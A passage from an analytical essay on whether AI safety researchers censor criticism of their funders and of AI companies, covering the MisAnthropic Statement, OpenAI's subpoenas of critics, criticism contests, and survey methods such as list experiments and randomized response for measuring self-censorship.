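The most useful example is Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and wrote six of the posts. FAR.AI has received $12 million from Open Philanthropy for its grant program alone. He had a great deal to lose if the funder punished people for criticizing AI companies, and he evidently didn't think it would.

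The list provides less evidence about criticism of Anthropic. The number in an X post's address encodes when it was published, and 22 of the 29 posts date from two short periods in 2024, May 17 to June 6 and September 25 to October 1. In the first, the head of one of OpenAI's safety teams resigned in protest and Vox revealed that the company had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it. In the second, OpenAI's chief technology officer left and news came out that the company planned to free its business from the control of its nonprofit board. Many of the posts were therefore probably about OpenAI, the company Habryka thought it had become safe to criticize. Only one of the 32 links has Anthropic in its address, and it leads to an essay in which the researcher Stephen Casper assesses some of the company's technical work.

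The list of examples refutes the claim that no grantee dared to criticize an AI company. But it could not show how common self-censorship was, even if every entry were correct, because it leaves out the people who wanted to speak and did not. After removing the funder's staff and the two journalists, 12 critics remain. If 15 grantees wanted to criticize an AI company in 2024, 80% of them did so, and there was little to worry about. If 150 wanted to, only 8% did.

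### The MisAnthropic Statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement* provided a better opportunity to see who would criticize Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released it on November 18, 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, and invited people to sign it.

The three-sentence text accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, after the company itself warned that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that served its own interests. It ends by declaring that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and calling on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". An introduction concedes that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but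 says the text singles out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company.

Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, summarizes the more specific charges that CAIS published alongside it. CAIS objected that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages. It also said the company had dropped its unilateral pause commitments from its Responsible Scaling Policy that February and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

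By Habryka's account, this was the riskiest way for a grantee to criticize Anthropic, since it contained no praise and gave a harsh overall verdict. Yet 92 people signed on the first day, and Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, put the total at about 430 by the following evening. Early signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three Fields Medalists and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told reporters that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" except the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance is good for the world.

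Few of the first 92 signatories seem to have depended on a safety funder. Nearly half listed a professorship, and others were authors or ran technology companies. Several led safety groups, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and the heads of three organizations that campaign for a pause in AI development. These groups already opposed the companies openly. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also signed. In 2024, Habryka had listed the institute among the organizations that could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money.

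Casper is the only one of the first 92 signatories who is also in Muehlhauser's list of examples. By 2026 he was an assistant professor at Harvard. None of the 92 listed an affiliation with Redwood Research, FAR.AI or MATS, which have all had large grants from Coefficient. But none listed Lightcone either, which no longer had a Good Ventures grant to lose. A group could also be missing because CAIS never approached it.

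### Hendrycks's explanation for the missing names

Hendrycks's explanation, according to a summary of his post on the news site Digg, was that some groups agreed with the statement in private but feared for their relationships or funding.

Hendrycks's account comes closer to describing a chilling effect in AI safety than most of the earlier testimony. The ten anonymous critics of effective altruism wrote about a general fear, and the LessWrong employee gave no examples. Hendrycks described organizations that declined to sign a particular text at a known time. If his account is accurate, they agreed with the criticism but expected voicing it to hurt them.

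But he did not name the groups, and the claim reaches the public secondhand. The words "relationships or funding" could also describe several situations. One research group might need Anthropic to give it early access to new models. Another might fear that Coefficient won't renew its grant, and a third might hope for donations from Anthropic's staff. Someone might also have a spouse or an old friend at the company. Only the group worried about renewal depends on an existing funder, and a guaranteed grant would not help with the need for model access or the personal ties.

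Hendrycks also had reasons to favor this explanation. His organization had run the campaign, and saying that absent groups were afraid reflects better on it than saying they were unconvinced. In 2023 he had become an adviser to xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, signed the statement after leaving to start another company. None of this makes Hendrycks's account false, and he was better placed than anyone else to know what the groups had told CAIS.

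They may not have told CAIS the whole truth, however. The most polite way for a director who dislikes the wording to decline is to say that she agrees but can't risk signing. The organizer is then less likely to argue with her, and she keeps his goodwill. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made a similar claim about private opinion in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). He said that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed". Those researchers did not put their own names to the claim. They may be afraid, or they may hold the view less firmly than he does.

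The way the list grew offers a partial check on Hendrycks's claim. Groups that CAIS approached before publication didn't know who else would sign, and each may have worried about being the only grantee on a short list of Anthropic's opponents. Two days later, they could have joined about 430 others. In Granovetter's threshold model, any group that needed fewer than 430 others to sign first should then have signed. Groups that still didn't sign either had a reason that more signatures couldn't remove or cared only about how many other grantees had signed, since professors' signatures don't make it harder for a funder to drop a small nonprofit.

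### Other reasons not to sign

Someone could also think the statement was wrong, or partly wrong. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published three weeks before the statement, gave a mixed verdict on the company. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic sometimes made substantial sacrifices to do admirable things and had a relatively strong, though still inadequate, safety culture, but that at other times it was deeply disappointing. He thought a company could be the best available and still not good enough. Someone with that opinion might agree that Anthropic wasn't safe but refuse to say so in a statement that left out the company's merits.

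The charge about regulation is open to a similar objection. Mowshowitz's assessment of a bill that Anthropic drafted gives the charge some support. He thought the bill was stronger in some ways than its main rival in Congress and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. But Anthropic had also given $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and a policy director who worked with that group could fairly think "self-serving" was too simple a description.

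Who else signs also matters. Émile Torres signed, and Cremer and Kemp had stopped working with Torres partly because they expected readers to dismiss any argument with Torres's name on it. A safety researcher might have the same worry about signing alongside Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster. Other groups may avoid all joint statements, or think they can achieve more by talking to Anthropic's staff in private. Those talks could depend on the relationship Hendrycks mentioned, so a director might honestly cite both the private talks and the relationship as reasons for not signing.

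An Anthropic spokesperson responded to this kind of criticism in an article by Nolan published ten days after the statement, saying that the company had tried to show that it is possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to that vision. The reply did not address the charges about Anthropic's pause commitments or its lobbying.

Some critics made a more detailed case under their own names. On the day of the listing, Soares published *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He argued that anyone who builds a technology that threatens everyone's life, because they expect to do it more safely than their competitors, must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He did not claim to know whether building it for that reason is moral. He accused Amodei of avoiding the issue in a television interview that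 September. When the interviewer asked whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei insisted that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic, which Coxon promptly denied.

The general charge that Anthropic is racing reached the public through many prominent critics, even though some grantees kept quiet. But groups that test Anthropic's models or work with its researchers may know things that a mathematician or a novelist doesn't, and nothing in the statement required inside knowledge. If fear keeps those groups from publishing what they have learned, the statement's many prominent signatories don't make up for the loss.

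### What Moskovitz said the next day

Moskovitz, the donor whom grantees might have feared offending, then criticized Anthropic himself. In a statement quoted in the article that Jacobine reproduces, he said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", that AI was moving too fast, and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. He had said similar things on social media.

A grantee who wants to argue that Anthropic is going too fast should now see little risk of angering Moskovitz, because she would be agreeing with him. If his statement lowered her estimate of that risk from 5% to 1%, it reduced her expected loss of funding as much as cutting her dependence on Good Ventures by four-fifths would have.

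It offers less reassurance about other criticisms. Moskovitz asked everyone at the frontier to slow down, whereas the statement singled out Anthropic and attacked its motives, which he may think goes too far. He also speaks only for himself and Tuna, and a program officer with former colleagues at Anthropic might take an attack on the company more personally than he does. If the timing mattered, his request came a day too late to reassure any group that had already turned CAIS down.

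His remark also complicates the simplest theory about investments, that investors want grantees to protect the value of their shares. He urged the company to slow down on the first day the public could buy its stock, when the nonprofit that held his old stake could gain billions of dollars from investors' enthusiasm. Anthropic employees who haven't sold their shares may feel differently.

### Legal pressure from the companies

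Companies can also burden their critics without involving a funder. In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early donor, over its plan to restructure. As part of its defense, it sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized the plan or the company.

OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI legislation, and The Midas Project, a watchdog run by Tyler Johnston. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote that October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand for private messages, including some about a California AI safety bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode, and he thought OpenAI was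 using the lawsuit to intimidate its opponents. Joshua Achiam, who led a team at OpenAI, wrote publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great".

Unlike a refused grant, a subpoena like this has a date and a named sender, so everyone knows that it happened and who was responsible. The recipient can also ask a judge to narrow it. But a critic has to pay a lawyer even if they have done nothing wrong, and having several funders doesn't prevent that. If answering a subpoena costs $50,000, a group with an annual budget of $200,000 loses a quarter of it. Johnston said that insurers had turned his group down afterwards, and pointed out that making an organization uninsurable is one way to limit what it says.

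Silence caused by fear of the legal process would fit Schauer's original idea of a chilling effect very well. It isn't evidence that funders discourage dissent, and a funder could even help by paying for the critic's lawyer.

The two kinds of pressure can combine, though. If a company demands to know who funds its critics, a donor who values privacy may switch to a quieter group. The critic would then lose money because of the company's action, although the donor chose to withdraw it.

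Contracts can also keep people from criticizing AI companies, and outsiders might wrongly blame funders for that silence. OpenAI had threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. It abandoned the practice in May 2024, after Vox reported it. Anthropic had put similar promises into some severance agreements, and backed away from them after the reports about OpenAI. An Anthropic co-founder said the wording had been unclear, but some former employees disputed this.

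Many people move from AI companies to safety nonprofits. When one of them declines to comment on her old employer, her new colleagues may assume she is worried about the next grant, when the reason is actually a contract she may not be allowed to mention.

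## The case that the effect is overstated

Contracts and legal bills explain some of the silence that people blame on funders. Skeptics of the chilling effect go further and argue that AI safety funders tolerate a lot of criticism and sometimes fund it. Some of their arguments count only against retaliation, and grantees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation even if it never happens. To rebut the chilling effect itself, skeptics have to show that grantees speak up when they have criticisms, or that they stay quiet for reasons other than fear of the funder.

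### Criticism is easy to find

The Effective Altruism Forum, which many of Open Philanthropy's grantees read, contains a lot of criticism. One writer counted 490 posts under its tag for criticism of effective altruism. Readers often upvote critics. Muehlhauser's corrections, posted as lukeprog in November 2024, scored 164 points, and the replies from Jason and Habryka pressing him about Good Ventures scored 52 and 50.

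The votes are evidence that the community is willing to hear its main funder criticized. But votes on the forum are anonymous, so a grantee can approve of Habryka's comment without anyone at Good Ventures knowing. Some of his 50 points may come from people who agree with him but would rather not say so themselves.

The best testimony for the skeptics comes from David Thorstad, a philosopher whose blog was called *Ineffective Altruism*. In 2023 he wrote that effective altruists regularly invited him to speak because of the blog, and that many of his readers, perhaps most, came from the movement and often read his criticisms in full. He found them more open to critics than many other communities he belonged to. He had said the same to a senior academic critic of the movement the day before.

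He also wrote that he had sometimes been frightened, because people get angry when "billions of dollars and lifetimes of work" are at stake. He couldn't promise that he would never face a sanction, and he didn't want to speak for critics in other positions. That last qualification matters most here, because an academic philosopher can build a career outside the movement, and the people who invite him to conferences don't decide whether to renew his budget. In the same discussion, another philosopher wrote that he talked to lots of people who found longtermism implausible but had concluded, rationally in his view, that it wasn't smart to say so.

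The most visible critics may be the people with the least to lose. Suppose 1,000 people post on a forum and 100 of them depend on its main funder. If 5% of the other 900 criticize the funder each year, the forum will have 45 critics even if every grantee is silent.

Much of the criticism is also about the movement's ideas. In 2023 a forum user who thought there were few specific criticisms of Open Philanthropy started a thread to collect some. The abundance of criticism does refute the strongest version of the chilling claim, that nobody dares to speak. But finding out how many dependent grantees hold back would require looking at the grantees separately. Muehlhauser's list of people who criticize AI companies comes closer to that, but it leaves out criticism of the funder.

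### Grants to people who disagree

Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who had major disagreements with fundamental premises of its work on global catastrophes. Some of them doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk at all. Outsiders can't check the number, because grant records don't list recipients' opinions, but they can find examples.

Open Philanthropy's *Princeton University AI R&D Benchmark* records a grant of $863,143 for a project led by Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his skepticism about AI catastrophe. The project is developing a test of how well AI systems can do AI research. The grant doesn't pay for essays against the funder's views, but the funder did trust a skeptic to develop the test.

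The Forecasting Research Institute is a better example, because its work publicly undercut the case for Open Philanthropy's largest bet, AI safety. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which participants estimated the chances of various global disasters. Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for the tournament, but that December it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute* (2023) lists another $150,000 for a project that brought together forecasters who disagreed about the danger from AI. Later in 2023 Open Philanthropy called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to its AI worldview and gave the institute a $75,000 prize. Open Philanthropy (2025) then recommended a further $10.08 million over three years, up from the $6.3 million it recommended in 2022.

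These recipients didn't have to hide their doubts to get money, which is evidence against retaliation for disagreement about AI risk and weaker evidence against a chilling effect on that subject. But both think the danger is smaller than Open Philanthropy does. Narayanan's doubts don't suggest that anybody at Good Ventures did harm, whereas someone who thinks the danger is larger, and that the funder has made things worse by helping AI companies, is accusing the funder as well as disagreeing with it.

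Tolerance by the staff also doesn't guarantee tolerance by the donor, as Habryka suspected, and a grantee has to satisfy both.

### Prizes for criticism

Funders have also paid for criticism directly. *Announcing a contest EA Criticism and Red Teaming* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022) offered prizes for critical work on effective altruism's ideas, organizations and practices. Open Philanthropy ran its own contest the following year.

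| | Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, 2022 | AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the prize money | FTX Future Fund | Good Ventures |
| Entries | 341 | 135 |
| Prizes | $120,000 for 31 entries | $225,000 for 6 entries |
| Subject | Anything in effective altruism | When very capable AI will arrive, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe |
| Published winners aimed at the donor who paid | None | None |

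Several winners in 2022 criticized Open Philanthropy's work. Jennifer Lin received $20,000 for questioning the assumptions in a report on AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra, who worked there. Nuño Sempere received $5,000 for arguing that the $200 million Open Philanthropy spent on criminal justice reform had done less good than its grants in global health and development. Michael Plant received $1,000 for a philosophical review of how it chose between causes. These three prizes make up $26,000 of the $120,000. The announced judging panel included Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, Zachary Robinson.

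The judges were less comfortable with criticism of motives. They praised Sempere for taking on such an important organization, but at least one felt that his section on why it had made the grants "insinuated more than was warranted". Vaintrob and colleagues had cautioned entrants against questioning a specific person's motives, especially without asking that person first. This is sensible advice for most debates, but it is awkward when one couple supplies most of the money, because a critic can hardly discuss why Good Ventures funds what it does without discussing what Moskovitz and Tuna want.

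The contest's panel also had a chance to reward criticism of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fund was paying for the contest. *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, a pseudonymous entry from August 2022, argued that the movement had an incentive to protect his reputation and stifle internal critics, and that a scandal involving him would damage the movement. The ten anonymous critics later cited this entry. It won nothing, although one panelist recommended it separately for highlighting an important risk. FTX collapsed about ten weeks after the author wrote it.

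The entry's failure doesn't show that the judges were protecting Bankman-Fried. More than 300 other entries also failed, and the panelist who recommended this one disagreed with some of its claims. The author wasn't a dependent grantee, since they had no funding for the post and no affiliation with the movement, but they admitted to an incentive not to antagonize the jury. Two of the three runners-up that criticized particular organizations also came from anonymous accounts, so some entrants didn't feel safe using their names despite the offer of a prize.

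Mowshowitz objected to the effective altruism criticism contest as a whole in *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022). He listed 21 assumptions that he thought the movement took for granted, and argued that it welcomed criticism that accepted them but treated criticism of the assumptions themselves as a mistake. He saw this attitude in the contest's rules, which favored "constructive" entries that recommended a specific action. He wrote that asking critics for a solution is a common way to discourage them from reporting a problem.

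The judges gave his post $1,000, which is some evidence against its thesis. They also gave $1,000 to a philosophical paper by Thorstad and another $1,000 to a commenter who had rebutted it. The largest prize, $25,000, went to Alex Bates for rebuilding GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models and proposing better ways to handle uncertainty. That work is valuable, but it is very different from telling a donor that he is harming the world.

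The AI Worldviews Contest had a narrower subject. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked for essays on two questions: how likely AI able to do nearly all valuable work was to exist by 2043, and how likely such AI, if developed by 2070, was to escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe. An essay about Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic would have been off topic.

Open Philanthropy paid well for disagreement within that subject. Schukraft reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that one of the two $50,000 first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets were not expecting such AI within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who rejected an argument, based on human evolution, that AI systems will suddenly become dangerous. David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that AI systems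 are very unlikely to deceive their trainers by default. Earlier that year, a commenter had complained that the field ignored a series of posts on this question. If those posts were Wheaton's work, Open Philanthropy rewarded a criticism that his peers had neglected.

When a reader asked whether the essays had made Open Philanthropy less worried, Schukraft answered that they hadn't changed the judges' views much. Open Philanthropy also used to commission academic reviews of its better-known reports. Thorstad recalled that some were unenthusiastic and that Open Philanthropy didn't always act on them. A funder may have good reasons to reject criticism it has paid for, and rejecting it isn't retaliation.

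Both contests are evidence that funders don't punish criticism of ideas, and the first is also evidence that they don't punish criticism of past grants. They are weaker evidence against a chilling effect. Vaintrob and colleagues offered the money partly because they believed people were producing too little good criticism. They blamed weak rewards for careful, thankless work such as fact-checking, and didn't mention grantees' fear of losing money. A prize can make up for weak rewards, but a $5,000 prize won't persuade a director to risk losing $1.4 million.

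### Most applicants fail anyway

A critic whose grant application fails wasn't necessarily rejected for the criticism, because funders turn down most applicants. Muehlhauser wrote that his team declined the vast majority of the opportunities it came across. Other funders can be just as selective. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. It shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grantees, at most 7.5% of those who applied.

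At a funder with that success rate, a refusal is even weaker evidence than in the earlier example. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the funder rejects every critic should raise that estimate only to about 21% after a critic is refused.

However, the same low acceptance rate would also make a vindictive funder hard to detect. If 30 critics applied to a fair funder that accepted 7.5% of applications, there would be a 10% chance that it rejected them all. So even an unbroken run of rejections would prove little, and the high rejection rate can't show that a funder is fair. A funder can also pass over critics without rejecting an application. If Coefficient's staff look for founders themselves, as lukeprog described, and avoid approaching a known critic, she may never know that they considered her.

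Low odds of funding do give new applicants less reason to stay quiet. Someone with a 7.5% chance of a $200,000 grant can lose at most $15,000 in expectation by annoying the funder, while a director with a 90% chance of renewing a $1.4 million grant can lose up to $1.26 million. The argument from high refusal rates works best for outsiders, who already have the least reason to censor themselves. It doesn't apply to a grantee who criticizes her funder and then loses a renewal that almost everyone else gets.

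### Mistaken fear

People who fear losing funding may also be wrong about the risk. Cremer was unconvinced by the arguments of the senior scholars who warned her about funding, and Muehlhauser found that most guesses about his team's refusals were wrong. No known case clearly shows a funder cutting a grant because of criticism. These are decent grounds to suspect that grantees overestimate the danger, although nobody knows the true risk well enough to say by how much.

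If grantees do exaggerate the risk of losing funding, that reflects better on the funders, but the grantees still keep quiet. Suppose ten directors each have $1.4 million at stake and value speaking at $50,000. The true risk of losing the money is 2%, which makes the expected loss $28,000, so all ten would speak if they knew the risk. But they have to guess. Five put it at 3% or less and speak. The other five overestimate it at 5% or more, which makes the loss they expect at least $70,000, so they keep quiet and half the criticism is lost.

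The five who speak will probably keep their grants and may conclude that their colleagues are timid. They would be right that the risk is low, but an outsider who relied on their experience would miss the half who stay silent. The argument is therefore evidence against retaliation, or at least against frequent retaliation, but its explanation of why grantees are silent assumes that the chilling effect exists.

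A contest might dispel some of the fear. Vaintrob and colleagues hoped to break "patterns of pluralistic ignorance", in which people underestimate how skeptical others are. Someone who discovers that her colleagues share her doubts has less to fear from them, but she still knows little about how the donor would react.

### Silence as good judgment

Some people stay quiet because they think a criticism is unfair, not ready or better made in private. Vaintrob and colleagues warned that criticism isn't valuable just because it is critical, and that answering an ill-considered attack can be stressful and time-consuming. A director who hears a damaging rumor about her funder and waits for evidence isn't censoring herself in the sense used here.

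Criticism that seems to be missing may also have been sent privately to the people it was meant for. One of the 2022 prizes went to an unpublished entry that Sempere had sent directly to the organization it criticized. The judges accepted that keeping it private would lead to a better outcome, but encouraged him to explain within 12 months how the organization had responded, or to publish the entry if it hadn't dealt with the main points. Until then, an outsider counting public criticisms would have missed it.

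In the 2023 thread that invited criticism of Open Philanthropy, the author listed well-funded technical research groups, all in the San Francisco Bay Area, and concluded that close connections with Open Philanthropy's employees seemed almost necessary for getting money. A commenter pointed out that the list included only some of the groups funded, and supplied public figures for the larger grants of the previous two years. The commenter agreed that grantmakers and grantees in Berkeley shared friends, parties and offices, but thought this was mainly because people in the field move to where their colleagues are. The author could have avoided the error by asking someone before posting, but readers still ended up better informed than if the author had said nothing.

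Unlike the argument about mistaken fear, this one counts against the chilling effect itself, because silence that comes from good judgment isn't caused by fear. But good judgment and fear are hard to tell apart, even for the person staying silent. In August 2022, a grantee of Bankman-Fried's who had doubts about him could have told herself that it would be unfair to air them without evidence of wrongdoing. She might have been right. But she also had a grant to protect, and if she would have published the same doubts about a donor who didn't fund her, then fairness wasn't her reason for staying silent.

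## How self-censorship could be measured

A researcher can estimate how many people in a group hold back criticism, and whether those with the most funding at stake do so more than others, even if it may be impossible to find out why a particular grantee kept quiet. Researchers in public health, psychology and political science have tried this in their own fields. Nobody appears to have published a survey asking AI safety grantees whether they hold back criticism of their funders, so any figures for them have to be hypothetical.

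### Surveys in other fields

The simplest method is to ask researchers what their funders did. For *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (2021), McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues contacted researchers from 208 trials of programs meant to improve diet, exercise, sexual health, smoking or substance use. They asked about seven kinds of interference, such as pressure to change the conclusions or attempts to discredit the research team. Researchers from 104 trials replied. Of the 98 who answered these questions, 18 reported at least one kind. The most common, reported by 9%, was a funder's reluctance to publish results it considered unfavorable.

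Half the authors didn't reply. McCrabb and colleagues calculated that the true rate of interference would be 9% if none of these authors had experienced it and 59% if all of them had. The survey also covered only published trials, so it missed any trial that a funder had suppressed completely. Nobody reported interference by a philanthropic funder, but the sample was too small to show that foundations behave better than government agencies.

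Questions about what funders did also miss people who censored themselves before any funder had to act. Johnson's *US researchers report self-censorship, stress, and recruiting challenges* describes a survey that covers such self-censorship better. It involved 280 American academics and concerned the Trump administration's science policies since January 2025. According to Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, over half had reviewed or changed keywords in their proposals, which may just be ordinary tailoring. But 43% had warned students or collaborators to be careful what they said publicly, and more than a third had abandoned research plans.

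Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, a separate survey, found that only 8% of respondents had personally had a federal grant canceled in 2025. The two surveys had different samples, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, they fit what Kempner found among NIH researchers, many of whom changed their work although none had lost a grant.

Other surveys ask about opinions that people are reluctant to express. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues invited 4,603 professors to take part, and 470 answered at least some questions. The professors rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that each of ten taboo conclusions was true and how reluctant they would be to share their opinion of it, for example at a conference. Those who were more confident in the conclusions reported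 more self-censorship. Judging the profession's opinion by what professors said in public would therefore underestimate support for these conclusions.

Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship as untenured ones, and as much fear of the consequences, including dismissal. If grantees are similar, a guaranteed grant might do little to make them speak more freely. Researchers studying grantees therefore have to measure fear of funders separately from fear of colleagues, or they will attribute the effects of both to funding.

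Only 470 of the 4,603 professors answered, about 10%, and people who censor themselves may be especially wary of a survey about self-censorship. If half of the respondents had reported holding back, the share among all the professors could have been anywhere from 5% to 95%. The sample resembled the profession in age, sex, rank and politics, but respondents could still have differed from nonrespondents in candor.

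A researcher could also check whether people's funding predicts their conclusions, without relying on what they say about themselves. Medical researchers do this when they compare industry-funded trials with independent ones. For AI safety, one might collect every report on whether companies' voluntary safety policies work, remove the names of authors and funders, and have readers score how favorable each report is. If reports by Coefficient's grantees scored higher, funding and conclusions would be correlated. But a funder that picks people who already agree with it would produce the same pattern, so this test can't distinguish self-censorship from selection.

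### List experiments

A grantee who is afraid to criticize her funder may also be afraid to admit it. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that a sensitive topic distorts an answer only when four conditions hold: the respondent has somebody in mind, believes this person could learn her answer, believes she knows which answer they prefer, and expects to suffer if she gives a different one. A grantee who fills in her funder's own questionnaire could easily meet all four. Indirect survey methods are designed to assure her that nobody can learn her answer.

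In a list experiment, respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them without saying which. The researcher randomly divides them into two groups. One group of grantees might see four harmless statements:

- I have worked at an AI company.
- I have taught a university course.
- I spoke at a conference in the past year.
- I have moved to another city for a job.

The other group sees these four and a fifth: "I have kept back a criticism of my main funder because publishing it might cost us money." Chance made the groups similar, so any difference in their average counts should come from the fifth statement:

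share who held back = mean count with the sensitive statement − mean count without it

If the averages are 1.75 and 1.50, the estimate is 0.25, or 25%.

Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey on vote buying in Kenya's 2007 election. Based on their published counts, people who saw only the harmless statements said that 1.73 applied to them on average, compared with 1.96 for people whose list also included having voted for a party or politician because of a gift of money. The difference suggests that about 23% had sold their vote, well above the share who admitted it when asked directly.

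The main weakness is precision. With 400 respondents in two equal groups, and counts that have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is

√(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.10

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times this, or about ±20 percentage points. An estimate of 25% would mean that between 5% and 45% of grantees had held back, a range too wide to settle much. Asking the same 400 people directly would give a margin of about ±4 points.

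Blair and colleagues estimate that a typical list experiment needs 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000, so it is worth using only if people would distort their direct answers a lot. Their *Errata* puts the break-even point at 5.6 points of distortion for a survey of 1,000. By the same arithmetic, a list experiment among 400 grantees would make sense only if they would distort their direct answers by more than about 9 points. The distortion was smaller than 10 points in most of the subjects Blair and colleagues reviewed, though people overstated their support for authoritarian governments by 14.2 points on average.

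A double list experiment would be more precise. Everyone answers two lists, and the sensitive statement appears on one list for half the respondents and on the other list for the rest. This halves the variance and cuts the margin of error from ±20 to ±14 points. But it would still be too imprecise for the comparison that matters most here, between dependent and independent grantees. Even with 2,000 respondents, a researcher could reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it were more than 20 points.

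*Confidence interval for the sensitive fraction in Item Count Technique model* (2024) points out that the method also fails to protect anyone who reports that every statement applies, because that answer reveals that the sensitive one does. The harmless statements should therefore include at least one that is true of few people.

Estimates can also be biased when the same admission embarrasses some people and flatters others, as simulations in *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) showed. Among grantees, a director with a renewal pending may want to hide that she held back, while somebody whose grant has ended may be happy to say that he kept quiet for fear of the funder.

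### Randomized response

In 1965, Warner proposed another way to hide individual answers. Respondents privately roll dice or flip a coin to decide whether to answer the sensitive question. *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) found surprisingly few applications of the technique.

*How to Improve the Efficiency of Randomised Response Designs* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and van der Heijden, 2005) describes a randomised response design that uses two dice. Respondents who roll a total of 2, 3 or 4 say yes whatever the truth, and those who roll 11 or 12 say no. Those who roll 5 to 10 answer truthfully. A respondent may therefore have said yes only because the dice required it.

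The researcher can still work out the share of people for whom the true answer is yes, using four quantities:

- π is that share, which the researcher wants to know.
- λ is the share of respondents who say yes.
- p is the probability that the dice tell someone to answer truthfully.
- q is the probability that the dice dictate a yes, given that they dictate an answer.

A yes can come from a truthful answer, with probability pπ, or from the dice, with probability (1 − p)q. So

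λ = pπ + (1 − p)q

Subtracting (1 − p)q from both sides and dividing by p gives

π = (λ − (1 − p)q) / p

With these dice, 27 of the 36 possible rolls lead to a truthful answer, so p is 0.75. Of the other nine, six dictate a yes, so q is 2/3. If 160 of 400 grantees say yes when asked whether they have held back criticism for fear of losing money, λ is 0.40 and

π = (0.40 − 0.25 × 2/3) / 0.75 = 0.31, or 31%

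Dividing by p magnifies the random error. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) shows that the variance of the estimate is the variance of λ divided by p². In the example, the margin of error is about ±6 points, slightly larger than for a direct question but far smaller than the list experiment's ±20.

This precision comes with weaker protection for respondents. A funder that saw a grantee's yes could calculate a 71% chance that the grantee had held back, up from 31% before seeing it. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues suggest that researchers can take advantage of people's poor intuitions about probability, which lead respondents to overestimate how much the dice protect them. That would be a bad plan with AI safety researchers, because many of them would do the calculation before answering.

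Some people also say no even when the dice roll requires a yes, because they dislike appearing to confess. If a tenth of the grantees always said no, λ in the example would fall to 0.36 and the estimate to 26%.

Tests of the method against known facts have given conflicting results. *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, 2015) compared survey answers about a 2011 anti-abortion referendum in Mississippi with the official results. Estimates from direct questions were off by about 25 percentage points, those from a list experiment by 18, and those from randomized response by only 1.5.

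*More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) reported a much less encouraging result from 6,505 people recruited online. Participants could win $2 by lying about a roll of a die, and the researchers then asked whether they had been honest. The standard forms of randomized response produced no fewer false answers than a direct question. With a newer form, in which people say only whether their answers to two questions are the same, more cheaters confessed, but honest people were also made to look like cheaters.

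Rosenfeld and colleagues could compare only totals, in which errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Höglinger and Jann could check individuals in one of their games, which is a stricter test, but their participants had less to fear from answering truthfully than a grantee would. False confessions like the ones they found could seriously distort an estimate of self-censorship. If 10% of grantees had held back, and a tenth of the rest were wrongly counted as having done so because they misunderstood the instructions, the estimate would be 19%, nearly double the true figure.

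### Stories about who pays

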